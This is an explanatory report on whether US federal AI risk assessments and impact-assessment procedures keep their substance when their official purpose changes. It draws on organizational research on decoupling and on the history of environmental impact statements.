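# Whether AI risk assessments keep their substance when their official purpose changes

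## What a required AI risk assessment does and how an empty one differs

An AI risk assessment is an organization's review of an AI system, usually before using it, to establish what the system is for, how well it works and whom it could harm. Governments increasingly require these reviews, including from their own agencies, which use AI to help decide which benefit claims look suspicious or which job applicants advance. The official reason for the requirement can change with the government while the forms and deadlines stay much the same. In the United States, the Biden administration presented the assessment of federal AI as a protection for the public's rights and safety. From 2025, the Trump administration presented a similar procedure as part of an effort to speed adoption. A change in the official reason doesn't show whether officials still do the work the forms are meant to record,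 or whether they did it before.

### From the inventory to the appeal

The current US federal rules are a good example because they describe the steps in some detail. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) sets out what every agency must do before and after it starts using a risky AI tool. Vought issued it as director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management rules for federal agencies.

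A required risk assessment starts with the agency's AI use-case inventory, which its Chief AI Officer keeps. The agency sends the inventory to OMB every year and posts a public version online. Each entry describes a use rather than a product, so one chatbot can account for several entries. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies declare twenty everyday uses, such as sorting email or drafting documents, on a common list, and it exempts the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies altogether.

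Next an official sorts the uses by risk. A use is "high-impact" if the AI's output serves as a principal basis for a decision with a legal or otherwise significant effect on, for example, someone's rights, safety or access to credit, work or public services. Vought lists fifteen kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including detecting fraud against government services. An official who thinks a listed use does not meet the definition must tell the Chief AI Officer in writing. Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026), in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, linked the entries of three yearly inventories and found that the class an agency gives a use determines which questions about safeguards the agency has to answer.

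"Principal basis" is hard to define, and the best explanation comes from the director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM). In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, Kupor (2026) calls the inquiry "functional, not formal", meaning that it depends on what in fact justifies the decision. An AI summary is generally not a principal basis if the official also reads the applicant's file and reaches an independent conclusion. It is one if officials in practice just approve what the tool proposes, even when the formal process includes a review step. This seems a sensible rule, but applying it requires knowing what officials actually do.

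For high-impact uses, the agency must then follow a set of safeguards called "minimum practices". It must write a plan for reducing the risks and test the tool before deployment, under conditions that reflect the results it expects in real use, though Vought doesn't set a minimum result the tool must achieve. An agency that cannot see a vendor's code or model must still test the tool, either by querying the service and observing the outputs or by giving the vendor data to run.

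The central document is the AI impact assessment, which has seven required parts. The agency states the tool's purpose and its expected benefit over the current way of doing the job. It describes the data and how well they suit that purpose, and the possible effects of using or not using the AI on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. It also sets a schedule for reassessment and lists the costs. A reviewer from inside the agency who had no part in developing the tool then checks the assessment for gaps. The reviewer's comments go into the file and to the official who accepts the risk, whose signature is the seventh part. The reviewer can object but has no veto, and Vought encourages agencies to let the person responsible for the program's results sign, who may well be the person who most wants to use the tool.

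After deployment, the agency monitors the tool for errors and unlawful effects, trains the staff who act on its output, and offers people harmed by a decision a timely human review and, where appropriate, an appeal. These steps should produce monitoring records, training records and a written appeal procedure.

Agencies can be exempted from these practices in two ways. The first is a waiver of one or more practices, which the Chief AI Officer must personally sign after finding in writing that the practice would raise the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency sends the waiver to OMB within 30 days and publishes a summary. The second is an exemption for small, short pilots that the Chief AI Officer certifies. Otherwise, an agency must stop any high-impact use that does not comply. Each agency sets up its own review process. At OPM, a board under the agency's director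 reviews impact assessments at least every quarter, rules on waiver requests and can suspend a system's authority to operate (Ashmore, 2025, *AI Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21*).

### Two assessments of one tool

Suppose, to take an invented case, that an agency buys a tool to screen benefit claims for fraud. It receives 100,000 claims, of which 1% are fraudulent. The tool catches 90% of the fraud and wrongly flags 5% of the honest claims. Those sound like good figures. Worked through, they come to this:

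| | Fraudulent claims | Honest claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 4,950 | 5,850 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 94,050 | 94,150 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Only 900 of the 5,850 flags are correct, or about 15%. Honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones by 99 to 1, so a small error rate on honest claims produces far more flags than a high detection rate on fraudulent ones.

A careless test would miss this. If the vendor tries the same tool on 1,000 fraudulent and 1,000 honest claims, it flags 900 of the former and 50 of the latter, so about 95% of the flags are right, only because the mix of claims has changed. Overall accuracy is no better a guide, because the tool classifies 95% of the agency's real claims correctly, while a tool that never flagged anything would classify 99% correctly. *Measuring the right thing* (2025) therefore argues that assessors need to justify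 the metrics they choose, not just report them.

An assessment team that finds that only 15% of flags are correct can recommend changes. If a flag stops payment, the agency will cut off 4,950 honest claimants to catch 900 dishonest ones, so the team might recommend that a flag only open a review by a caseworker, with payments continuing in the meantime. Or it might ask for a stricter threshold. If the stricter version catches 70% of the fraud and flags 0.5% of honest claims, it produces 700 correct flags and 495 wrong ones. About 59% of flags are then correct, but the tool misses another 200 fraudulent claims. Deciding whether that is a good trade takes more than arithmetic, but the official who signs now knows which errors to expect, and the tool has been changed from the version the vendor delivered before it goes live.

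In the empty assessment, somebody has written "testing completed" under testing, the vendor's 95% figure under performance, and a sentence about the agency's commitment to fairness under impacts. A colleague from another office has initialled the review, and the official has signed. The tool goes live as delivered, and 4,950 people face a difficult month, even though every box is filled in and nobody needs to have lied.

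### Purpose, procedure and work

The two files could come from neighbouring offices under the same rule, with the same preamble. An assessment's official purpose, its written procedure and the work people do are therefore separate, and each can change while the others stay the same.

OMB's 2024 memo, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, presented its minimum practices as a response to AI that affects the public's rights and safety. The memo that replaced it puts adoption first but still requires testing, an impact assessment and an independent reviewer. FedScoop, a news site that covers federal technology, reported a similar pattern in the inventory instructions, which became shorter in 2025 but kept the extra questions for risky uses. These documents don't show how carefully anyone tested a given tool, before or after the change.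 Officials can fill in a form without thinking even when their stated mission is to protect claimants. Wanting faster adoption can also be a reason to test properly, since a fraud tool whose flags are mostly wrong wastes investigators' time.

A new purpose may well affect the work eventually, through budgets, staffing or the way officials read a phrase like "principal basis", but showing this takes evidence from the work itself. A new name or preamble is not enough, and officials may follow an unchanged procedure less diligently than before. Organizational researchers use the term decoupling for a gap between an organization's formal policy and what it does, and goal displacement for cases where following the rule becomes the aim. Lawyers have raised similar concerns. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that without a commitment to underlying principles,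 impact assessments can become "a mere procedural tool".

Kupor appended model wording to the hiring memo, with bracketed blanks, for finding that a use is not high-impact and for requesting a waiver. The wording is sensible help for busy offices, and it requires specific facts. But a finished determination can look tidy and still reveal little, because all the information is in what the office writes in the brackets.

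### Four tests of substance

An assessment has substance when it covers the risky uses, produces real evidence, is checked by someone independent, and can change or stop a deployment. Each of these leaves traces that an outsider with access could look for.

For coverage, the thing to do is to compare the inventory with contracts and with what staff say they use. The Small Business Administration, which backs loans to small firms, supplies an example uncomfortably close to the invented one. As FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) relates, the agency's inspector general came across a pilot for detecting fraud in pandemic loans that was missing from the inventory. Managers said that it was not high-impact, although the model could flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed. Pilots can escape the minimum practices, but OMB requires agencies to list them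 all the same. (The agency accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations.)

Coverage can also shrink when agencies reclassify uses. Das and colleagues found that 44 of the 272 uses agencies had classed as affecting rights or safety in 2024 were outside the high-impact category a year later. For most of the 44, agencies gave a template sentence as the reason or no reason at all. Some of these changes may have been correct, but no one can judge that without a reason. In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, makes the more basic objection that a tool can strongly influence an outcome and still fall outside the category.

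Real evidence consists of results that could have come out badly, namely the rate of each kind of error on the agency's own mix of cases, compared with the performance of the existing process. Timing is also a sign of whether an assessment has substance. In January 2026 FedScoop reported that the immigration enforcement agency ICE was already using an app called Mobile Fortify, which it classed as high-impact, although it had not finished the impact assessment or identified the potential impacts. Agencies had until April to comply, so this did not by itself break the rule, but the assessment cannot have informed the decision to deploy the app.

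The best evidence of an independent review is a reviewer from outside the project, written comments, and some response to them. Initials alone are weak evidence. The federal standard is modest, since the reviewer has the same employer as the developers. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, DTA (2025), allows the officer who fills in the assessment to come from the business area that is introducing the tool. If no independent review took place, a recorded waiver is more informative than a ticked box. FedScoop found that the Energy Department had waived independent review for a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, although, oddly, it had classed the tool as not high-impact.

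Consequence, the hardest sign to fake, is a dated change that follows from a finding, such as a new threshold, a narrower use, a delay or a shutdown. A plan to act does not count. Treasury's defined process for suspending access to non-compliant systems, for instance, would count only if Treasury had used it to suspend one. A lack of shutdowns does not necessarily mean the assessments are empty, because developers who expect a serious review may fix or drop bad tools before anyone has to stop them. Earlier drafts and design changes are therefore better evidence than the number of refusals.

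The empty file on the benefits tool fails three of the four tests. It passes only the coverage test, because the agency listed the tool and classified it correctly.

### What publication adds

Publishing an assessment is separate from doing it well. FedScoop reports that the Labor Department keeps its impact assessment form in a "secure repository" and reviews it on an ongoing basis. The assessments there may be excellent, but outsiders cannot check.

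A public entry also gives readers limited help in telling a good assessment from an empty one. For a deployed high-impact use, OMB prescribes nine questions about risk management. Agencies answer eight of them, including those on testing, the impact assessment and independent review, from a fixed set of choices. The ninth is a free-text field on the potential impacts and how the agency identified them. The two offices with the fraud tool could therefore give the same answers to all eight multiple-choice questions, and a reader would have only one paragraph of free text to judge by.

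Gaps in the public record are ambiguous too. Das and colleagues had to distinguish between blank answers, explicit negatives, "not applicable", "to be determined" and answers that an agency withheld, and only some of these suggest missing work. Publication can also run late. After the Department of Homeland Security updated its inventory in July 2026, a critic told FedScoop that a high-impact tool for immigration interviews had been operating for a full year before the public could learn from the inventory that it was in use. People who can open the files and question the staff can find out much more. The Small Business Administration's inventory did not indicate how its managers had classed the fraud pilot, and the inspector general found out by asking them.

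## Research since 1940 on rules that are followed without serving their purpose

Sociologists tried to explain why people follow rules that no longer do any good long before anyone assessed an AI system. Most of them studied procedures whose official purpose stayed the same, so their theories need some adapting to cover a change of purpose. The theories also disagree about whether officials are likely to keep doing the real work once nobody important wants it.

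### Merton's officials and Sills's volunteers

The usual starting point is *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940), a short essay by the American sociologist Robert Merton. An office that handles thousands of cases needs its staff to act predictably, so it rewards them for following the rules, for instance with promotion by seniority and a secure pension. Merton thought that organizations encourage a stronger attachment to the rules than the job needs, as a safety margin. Eventually officials treat obeying the rules as the job itself rather than as a way to get something done. Merton called this the displacement of goals. It does little harm in ordinary cases, where following the rule also achieves its purpose, but it causes trouble in cases that the drafters didn't foresee.

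Merton's example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian-born pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. Balchen had applied for US citizenship, which required five years of continuous residence. Officials ruled that the Antarctic voyage had interrupted his residence, although he had spent that time on an American-flagged ship, working for an American expedition.

Merton offers little data beyond cases like this one, so the essay is better read as a hypothesis than as a finding. Still, his officials follow empty procedures because they are too conscientious, which counters the common assumption that somebody lazy or cynical is always responsible. The essay also implies, oddly, that goal displacement may keep a procedure going when its purpose changes. Someone who tests AI tools because the rule requires testing has no reason to stop when a new government rewrites the rule's preamble.

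People can also become attached to the work itself. Scott (1987), in *The Adolescence of Institutional Theory*, quotes the sociologist Philip Selznick, for whom to institutionalize is to "infuse with value beyond the technical requirements of the task at ...". An official who is attached to the form will complete it, but a tester who takes pride in testing may also keep looking for errors the form doesn't cover.

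David Sills, a researcher at Columbia University, came closer to the question of a changed purpose in *The Volunteers* (1957). The book is a study of the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, the American charity behind the March of Dimes, and especially of its local volunteers. The charity had enlisted thousands of them against polio from 1938 onward, according to e-Volunteerism's *Volunteers, the March of Dimes, and the Fight Against Polio*, but the disease was becoming rare. The United States averaged 38,700 cases a year between 1950 and 1954 and had 5,500 in 1957, after the Salk vaccine arrived, according to the Lasker Foundation's *O'Connor, Basil*, a tribute to the charity's president.

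By then the charity had much that was useful beyond polio, including a network of local chapters, a famous fundraising campaign and volunteers who enjoyed the work. Sills argued that people in this position look for a new goal that their existing organization can serve, which is called goal succession. They don't always find one. Sills compared the charity with older organizations, including the YMCA, which had adapted its aims successfully, and the Woman's Christian Temperance Union, which had kept its old cause and lost influence.

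Like the YMCA, the charity now called the March of Dimes took on new goals. In 1958 it dropped "Infantile Paralysis" from its name (mentioned in passing in a newspaper report held by the Ann Arbor District Library). It announced a campaign against arthritis and birth defects and promised to keep helping polio patients for as long as they needed it (*Toward Greater Victories*, Utah Digital Newspapers). By its own account, it officially took its present name in 1979.

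So an organization can change its purpose and do real work for the new one. But the polio charity had advantages that a federal assessment office lacks. It chose its own new goal, and its members wanted it to survive, whereas a new administration sets an assessment office's goal, and the staff may not like it. Also, the charity kept its chapters and fundraising, but its polio work shrank because polio had declined.

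### Ceremony and confidence

The officials Merton described believe in their rules. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) describes organizations that need to have rules but do not necessarily need anyone to apply them.

The argument is that society comes to regard certain offices, professions and procedures as the proper way of doing things. An organization adopts them whether or not they help with the work, because having them makes it look responsible, which brings it money and protects it from accusations of negligence. But general rules often suit particular cases badly, and different outsiders may demand incompatible things, so applying every rule in earnest would disrupt the work. The organization therefore keeps the formal procedure for outsiders to see and lets its staff work as they think best, which is called decoupling. It also avoids close checks, because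 a close check "merely makes public a record of inefficiency and inconsistency".

Meyer and Rowan take many of their illustrations from schools and hospitals. "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients," they write. "Schools produce students, not learning." Schools and hospitals can show that a qualified person carried out a recognized activity, but they tend to play down data on whether it worked. They rely instead on what Meyer and Rowan call a logic of confidence and good faith. Colleagues assume that everyone is doing the job properly, and looking too closely would be an insult. Inspection then becomes a ceremony as well. Meyer and Rowan don't treat this as fraud. People who have publicly committed to the official picture often work hard behind the scenes to prevent anything embarrassing.

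Meyer and Rowan illustrate their theory with examples but have no dataset. The most useful part for this report is their account of where decoupling is likely. An organization has to keep its procedures and its work aligned if outsiders can judge its product, as customers and governments can judge a car, but it can survive by conforming to the rules if they can't, as with a school or a government bureau. An organization's position can also change. In their account, American schools once gave fairly specific training that people judged by its efficiency, and later offered a vaguer service that people judged by its certificates.

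A new official purpose therefore matters insofar as it changes who checks the results and how easily they can do so. Adoption, the newer purpose, is easier to count than the protection of rights, but this does not necessarily favour real assessment. The easiest thing to count is the number of tools in use, which can rise without good tests.

### Civil rights offices and their second justification

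Lauren Edelman applied these ideas to employment law, where the data were better. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work without clearly defining it and, as Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law* explains, left organizations to work out what the word meant and how to measure compliance. Edelman's *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992) describes how they responded. The law constrained procedures more than results, and the government enforced it weakly, but employers still needed to show that they were complying. They set up equal-opportunity offices and wrote anti-discrimination rules, which outsiders could see, and other employers copied them. In time, people came to equate compliance with having the office and the rules, so the organizations that the law was supposed to regulate had largely defined what complying with it meant.

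Edelman's evidence was a national survey of 346 organizations, which recorded when each had created such offices and rules. An earlier study, *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance* (1990), covered 52 organizations. Both used event-history models, which estimate which conditions make an event, such as the adoption of a rule, more likely at a given time. In the earlier study, Edelman found that the civil rights mandates of the 1960s had made arbitrary treatment of any employee look illegitimate, so fair-process rules spread well beyond cases of discrimination.

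Dates of adoption don't show what an equal-opportunity office actually did. Edelman called the new structures symbolic because they signalled attention to the law, but allowed that they could also have real effects, for example when the head of the office believed in its mission and pushed for it. A symbolic structure is therefore not necessarily an empty one, though people who cite this work sometimes use the two words interchangeably.

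*The Strength of a Weak State*, Dobbin and Sutton's study of the same period, describes the closest parallel to the federal AI case. It followed 279 organizations and found that new laws on employees' rights, covering equal employment, workplace safety and benefits, led them to create departments to manage compliance. Managers later stopped justifying these departments by the law and began to justify them as good business, under the heading of human resources management, so the departments outlived their original rationale. The rationale for assessing federal AI changed in a similar way in 2025, but by order and all at once, while personnel managers developed theirs gradually. The study's data cover when organizations created the departments, not whether the departments investigated complaints as thoroughly under the second rationale as under the first.

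### Following the procedure without reaching the goal

By the 1990s, auditing was an obvious way for governments to address decoupling. *The Audit Society* (1997), by the British accounting scholar Michael Power, is about why it often disappoints. Power drew on Britain in the 1980s and early 1990s, when auditing spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and environmental management. The book synthesizes policies and other people's studies and has no single body of data.

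An auditor usually can't watch a surgeon operate or judge whether a lecture was good, so the auditor checks the organization's own system of control, including its targets, records and review process. The organization responds by building systems that leave records auditors can examine. The auditor approves the system, and the public takes the approval as assurance about the surgery and the lectures. When a scandal shows that this assurance was misplaced, people tend to conclude that there was too little auditing, and the government orders more.

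Power saw two ways for this to go wrong. The organization may set up a special unit to deal with auditors while everyone else carries on as before, which is another case of decoupling. Or the audit may change the work, as professionals shift their effort toward whatever leaves a record. Power called this second outcome colonization, and it is harder to detect than decoupling because people do follow the procedure and the files look excellent. The independent reviewer in the US federal AI rules faces a similar problem, and may find an assessment complete without learning much about the tool.

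*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012), a review of earlier research, supplied the terms for this distinction. It separated the familiar gap between policy and practice from means-ends decoupling, in which an organization carries out its policy but doesn't get the intended result. With the benefits tool from the previous section, an agency that writes "testing completed" without running a test has a gap between policy and practice. If it instead faithfully runs the vendor's kind of test, on equal numbers of honest and fraudulent claims, it follows its policy but achieves little of the policy's purpose.

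Bromley and Powell argue that the second gap has become more common and more consequential than the first. As demands for accountability grow, organizations find it harder to ignore a policy outright, so they implement policies whose effects nobody can establish. To do this, they add internal structure. They also reform themselves perpetually and often divert resources from their core goals. *Decoupling revisited* (Bromley, Hwang and Powell, 2012), a companion study of US nonprofits, similarly distinguishes adopting a practice for show from carrying one out for show.

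Enforcing a rule more strictly can make it serve its purpose less well. Wijen (2014), in *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, considers voluntary sustainability standards, a field where cause and effect are hard to trace. To stop firms from merely pretending to comply, the people who run a standard write uniform rules and attach strong incentives to them. Firms then comply, but the uniform rules suit some places badly, and people there are no longer free to adapt them. The argument is conceptual, so it shows that this can happen but not how often. A decade later, *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) still urged researchers to move on from whether companies carry out their social-responsibility activities to what those activities do for the environment and society.

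### Procedures that became real

The findings so far are rather gloomy. This may be partly because a researcher who visits an organization once can see a gap between following a rule and serving its purpose, but can't see whether the gap later closes. Researchers who followed organizations for longer found that it sometimes does.

András Tilcsik's *From Ritual to Reality* (2010) is a case study of a government agency in a post-communist country, based on interviews, internal documents, and the agency's budget records. Under outside pressure, the agency had adopted a formal, rule-based procedure for deciding who got how much money. At first the procedure was a ritual. Staff produced the calculations, but senior officials went on allocating money at their own discretion.

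But to keep up the appearance of systematic budgeting, the agency had to recruit staff with the right training. Many of these newcomers thought that budgets should follow the procedure, unlike the older officials, whose habits came from the communist period. As the newcomers became more numerous and more senior, discretion became harder to defend, and eventually the agency allocated money according to the procedure. Tilcsik explains this end to decoupling by who works in an organization and what they believe.

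One agency can't show how common this is. Budgeting is also easy to check, because anyone with the records can compare the formula's result with the money paid. For AI assessments, the case suggests that staffing is worth watching. Competent testers hired to fill in forms may test the systems anyway. Assessments could also lose their substance if the people who believe in the procedure leave.

The school in Hallett's *The Myth Incarnate* (2010) became stricter much faster. Hallett spent two years observing and interviewing in an urban American elementary school that had long accepted accountability in principle, while teachers ran their classrooms more or less as they wished. Then a new principal, instructed to take accountability seriously, visited classrooms, checked teachers' work and enforced standards that had previously existed mainly on paper. Hallett calls this recoupling, which is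 when practice comes to match a formal commitment that people had been able to ignore.

The result was turmoil among the teachers, who no longer knew what counted as good work or what to expect from one day to the next. They came to remember the old arrangement as a working order that the principal had destroyed, and they organized against the change. This is evidence that enforcement can change ordinary work, and that the old gap between policy and practice had served the teachers in some way. Hallett studied the staff and their conflict, so the study doesn't show whether pupils learned more. In Bromley and Powell's terms, the principal closed the gap between policy and practice, but there may still have been a gap between means and ends.

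In *Making Self-Regulation More than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied a larger sample, using records from 1993 to 2003 on US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution. Some facilities had committed to policing their own compliance and reporting the violations they found, in return for reduced penalties from the Environmental Protection Agency. Such a commitment is easy to make, so Short and Toffel asked which facilities went on to improve their practices and results.

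Short and Toffel found that facilities were more likely to follow through on their commitments when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Both results would make sense if surveillance keeps managers' attention on a promise, while an immediate threat leads some of them to promise whatever will make it go away. Facilities with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to follow through, which suggests that self-policing may not reform the worst performers. They conclude that self-regulation can't replace enforcement based on deterrence.

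These findings may apply only partly to federal agencies. Facilities chose whether to make the commitment, and those that did may have differed from the others in ways that statistics don't fully capture. Agencies have no choice about the minimum practices for high-impact AI, so the finding about voluntary commitments has no clear counterpart. The finding about surveillance carries over better, and other research supports it. Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, found that ISO-certified firms in China adjusted how far they really complied with the international body's standards depending on what their customers wanted, how closely the customers monitored them, what sanctions they expected and what they were capable of.

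Organizations under the same pressure can also respond differently for less calculated reasons. In *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) studied 17 multinational corporations through 359 interviews with people inside and outside them. Some corporations deliberately decoupled policy from practice, which was tempting when outsiders knew much less than the firm did. Others did so unintentionally because their managers interpreted conflicting demands differently. The two can look alike from the outside, but they need different remedies. Better monitoring should deter a firm that is faking, but it will not by itself help one whose managers disagree about what the policy means.

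In these cases, a new statement of purpose never changed practice by itself. Staff who believed in the budgeting procedure put it into practice, a principal with authority over teachers got the school's rules followed, and many of the environmental promises were kept under inspection. If a government changes the preamble but leaves staff, authority and inspection as they were, this research gives little reason to expect risk assessments to gain or lose much substance.

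### Four predictions for a changed purpose

The first possibility is that the assessments become a formality. If agencies did them carefully because someone cared about the results, officials can keep the form and drop the effort once that person leaves or loses interest. Meyer and Rowan explain why this happens in general, and Short and Toffel provide the most direct evidence that outside attention makes a difference. If this possibility is correct, earlier files will contain test results, objections and changes to tools, while later files will have the same headings with less substance under them.

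Alternatively, the assessment work carries on by routine. Merton and Selznick both give reasons for this. After the official purpose changes, the same people run the same tests, look for the same harms and recommend the same sorts of fix. The quality of their work may be good or mediocre, but it changes only later, if at all, when experienced staff leave or someone rewrites the procedure.

Officials may instead put the procedure to real use for the new purpose, as the March of Dimes did when it used its chapters to fight birth defects. Assessors would then collect different evidence, such as processing time or cost per case, and officials would base decisions on it. An assessment could pass all four tests of substance and still give less protection to the people the original rule was for, because assessors would have stopped measuring what happens to them.

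The last prediction is that the procedure never had any substance, as was true in the early years of the budgeting Tilcsik studied. If so, the change of purpose did not weaken the procedure, and people who miss the old system have lost only its statement of purpose.

| Prediction | Files from before the change | Files from after the change | Where to look for a break |
|---|---|---|---|
| It empties | Real results, objections, changes to tools | Same headings, generic answers, few consequences | Soon after overseers stop asking |
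| It carries on by routine | Real results, or mediocre ones | Much the same | At staff turnover or a rewritten procedure |
| It serves the new purpose | Evidence about the old purpose | Evidence about the new purpose, with decisions that follow from it | In what assessors measure |
| It was empty all along | Generic answers, few consequences | Generic answers, few consequences | No break |

As the table shows, files from after the change aren't enough to tell whether a procedure lost its substance or never had any. That requires earlier records or accounts from people who worked there at the time. Without such evidence, a critic can't justifiably blame a 2025 decision for poor assessments in 2026, and a defender can't credit the new policy for good ones.

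Telling routine from a new use is harder, because two purposes often call for the same change, as with the stricter threshold for the benefits tool. Cases where the purposes conflict are more informative. For example, a prompt human review for people whose payments have stopped takes staff time and mainly helps claimants. If an agency that now aims at speed still provides that review and reverses wrong decisions, it is still serving the old purpose, out of routine or conviction. If it measures its processing time carefully but lets the reviews pile up, it is using the procedure for the new purpose.

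Parts of the same assessment may change in different ways. Testing might improve because program managers want tools that work, while the civil rights analysis becomes a template paragraph. A single verdict on the whole assessment would then be wrong about both parts.

Even a clear break in the files may not be due to the new purpose, because a new government may also cut staff, shorten the form and buy different tools in the same year. The best available check is to compare offices that received the same new purpose but kept different levels of staffing or outside inspection. If assessments deteriorated only in the offices that lost their testers, the new purpose is probably not the main cause. And since Crilly and colleagues found such varied responses to identical pressures, an average across agencies could hide important differences between them.

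Means-ends decoupling can occur under any of the four predictions. An agency may run every required test, record the results and change its tools accordingly, yet still make no better decisions for claimants. Only results from real use would show this, such as the share of flags that proved wrong after the tool went live.

Finally, the timing of a study affects its findings. A new principal can change a school within a year, but at the agency Tilcsik studied, the ritual became real practice only after a long turnover of staff, and attachments like those Merton described probably also fade slowly. Records from the first year or two after a change of purpose may show routine only because the people who learned the old purpose are still there. Older duties such as privacy assessments have been through several changes of government, so their files cover enough years to show a slower change.

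## Environmental, regulatory and privacy assessments under changing governments

US agencies have written environmental impact statements since 1970, cost-benefit analyses under a presidential order since 1981 and privacy impact assessments since 2003. All three duties have outlasted governments with opposed aims, but only cost-benefit analysis had its official purpose rewritten, by Clinton. Congress left the stated purposes of the environmental and privacy duties much as they were, so those two cases test how assessments fare when administrations differ in how much they want them done.

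### Environmental impact statements

President Nixon signed the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) on 1 January 1970. The Act requires the responsible official to write a detailed statement before a federal agency takes a major action that would significantly affect the environment, such as building a dam or issuing a permit for someone else's pipeline. The statement must cover the environmental impact, the harm the agency could not avoid, the alternatives, the balance between short-term use and long-term productivity, and any resources the action would commit irreversibly.

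The Act gave nobody the job of enforcing this duty. According to Bamberger and Mulligan's *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies* (2008), its drafters apparently expected the duty to enforce itself, and many agencies resisted it. Pressure to comply then came from outside the agencies. An executive order strengthened the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), a White House office that the Act had created, and the council issued increasingly detailed guidelines. Judges read the Act broadly and halted projects when agencies hadn't complied. Environmental groups could learn an agency's plans from the published statements and then sue.

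The best-known argument that environmental assessment changed agencies is Serge Taylor's *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984), which includes case studies of the Forest Service and the Army Corps of Engineers. Taylor observed that environmental concerns had officially become part of every agency's charter. As Bamberger and Mulligan summarize the book, an agency's environmental unit was effective if it was committed to the program and had autonomy, outside support and clear goals. Lawsuits are one form of outside support, because engineers who would rather ignore the staff ecologist have a reason to listen if a judge may later read the file.

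*Presidential Politics and Judicial Review* (Adelman and Glicksman, 2017) cites a less favorable 1978 study of the Corps' and the Soil Conservation Service's water projects. The study found that the duty to consider alternatives had only a cosmetic effect. Both accounts may be right. Agencies may have complied only superficially in the 1970s and taken the work more seriously as they hired people who could do it, as happened with the budgeting procedure that Tilcsik studied. Or the statements may have improved the details of projects without making agencies consider a different project or no project at all.

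In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court clarified how much the Act requires. The Forest Service planned to permit a ski resort in Washington State for up to 8,200 skiers at a time. In its impact statement, it estimated that the local mule deer herd might shrink by 15%, mostly because of private building around the resort. The state's game department thought the herd, which numbered about 30,000, could shrink by more than half. An appeals court ruled that the Forest Service could not issue the permit without a developed plan for reducing the harm.

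The Supreme Court disagreed. An agency must discuss ways to reduce the harm in reasonable detail, but it doesn't have to adopt them, and the Forest Service could lawfully have approved the resort even if it expected the whole deer herd to be lost. The Court wrote that the Act "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". The justices still thought the procedure "almost certain to affect the agency's substantive decision", because officials see the expected harm before they commit resources, and the public sees it too. The ski resort case offers modest support for this. The impact statement included the state's estimate of much greater harm alongside the Forest Service's own, and the official who approved the permit ordered measures to limit the damage. But the harm predicted in an impact statement cannot stop a project. Only a judge who finds the statement inadequate can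 stop it, and usually only until the agency writes a better one.

Court records therefore offer a rough way to compare administrations. If agencies took less care under presidents who favoured development, they should have lost more often. Adelman and Glicksman analysed about 500 district court cases and 320 appeals from 2001 to 2015. Under George W. Bush, plaintiffs won 48% of district court cases before judges appointed by Democratic presidents and 31% before judges appointed by Republicans. Under Obama they won 24% and 14%. (Adelman and Glicksman describe plaintiffs as 2.7 times more likely to win under Bush, which looks like a ratio of odds, since the rates themselves roughly doubled.)

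A fall of about half before both groups of judges suggests that the agencies' work had changed, or at least the decisions they were defending. But on appeal, panels made up entirely of Democratic appointees ruled for plaintiffs at about the same rate under both presidents, which is odd if the statements had become much better. Success rates also depend on which projects plaintiffs challenge, which cases agencies settle and, to a great extent, who the judge is. The Environmental Law Institute's *Environmental Cases Provoke Party Divisions Among Federal Judges* reports that in 325 NEPA cases from 2001 to 2004, plaintiffs with industry or development goals won 58% of the time before Republican appointees in district courts and 14% before Democratic ones.

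Direct measures of quality are harder to find. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used to grade other agencies' draft statements on two scales, one for the adequacy of the information and one for the environmental impact of the agency's preferred option. Tzoumis and Finegold (2000), in *Looking at the quality of draft environmental impact statements over time*, found that grades declined between 1970 and 1997, under presidents of both parties, and that top grades on both scales became harder to get. The drafts may have become worse, but the graders may also have become stricter. Length is no better a measure. The R Street Institute (2021), a free-market think tank, reports that the median statement shrank from 490 pages in 2016 to 312 in 2019, but warns that a shorter statement may do harm, since agencies that spent longer preparing their documents tended to do better in court.

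In 2025 both kinds of outside pressure weakened. At President Trump's direction, CEQ withdrew all its government-wide NEPA rules, effective that April, and told agencies to revise their own procedures within a year. Several had done so by July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (2025). The statutory duty remains, but a full statement is generally limited to 150 to 300 pages and has a two-year deadline.

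In May 2025 the Supreme Court decided *Seven County*, a case about 85 miles of new railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah. An appeals court had thrown out parts of the approval because the federal railway board hadn't properly examined the extra drilling at one end of the line and the extra refining at the other. All eight justices who took part voted to reverse. The Congressional Research Service's *Deference Squared* (2025) explains that five of them went further than the case needed, holding that courts owe agencies "substantial deference" on the scope, length and detail of an environmental impact statement. The other three would have held only that the board had no power to reject a railway because of the oil it carried.

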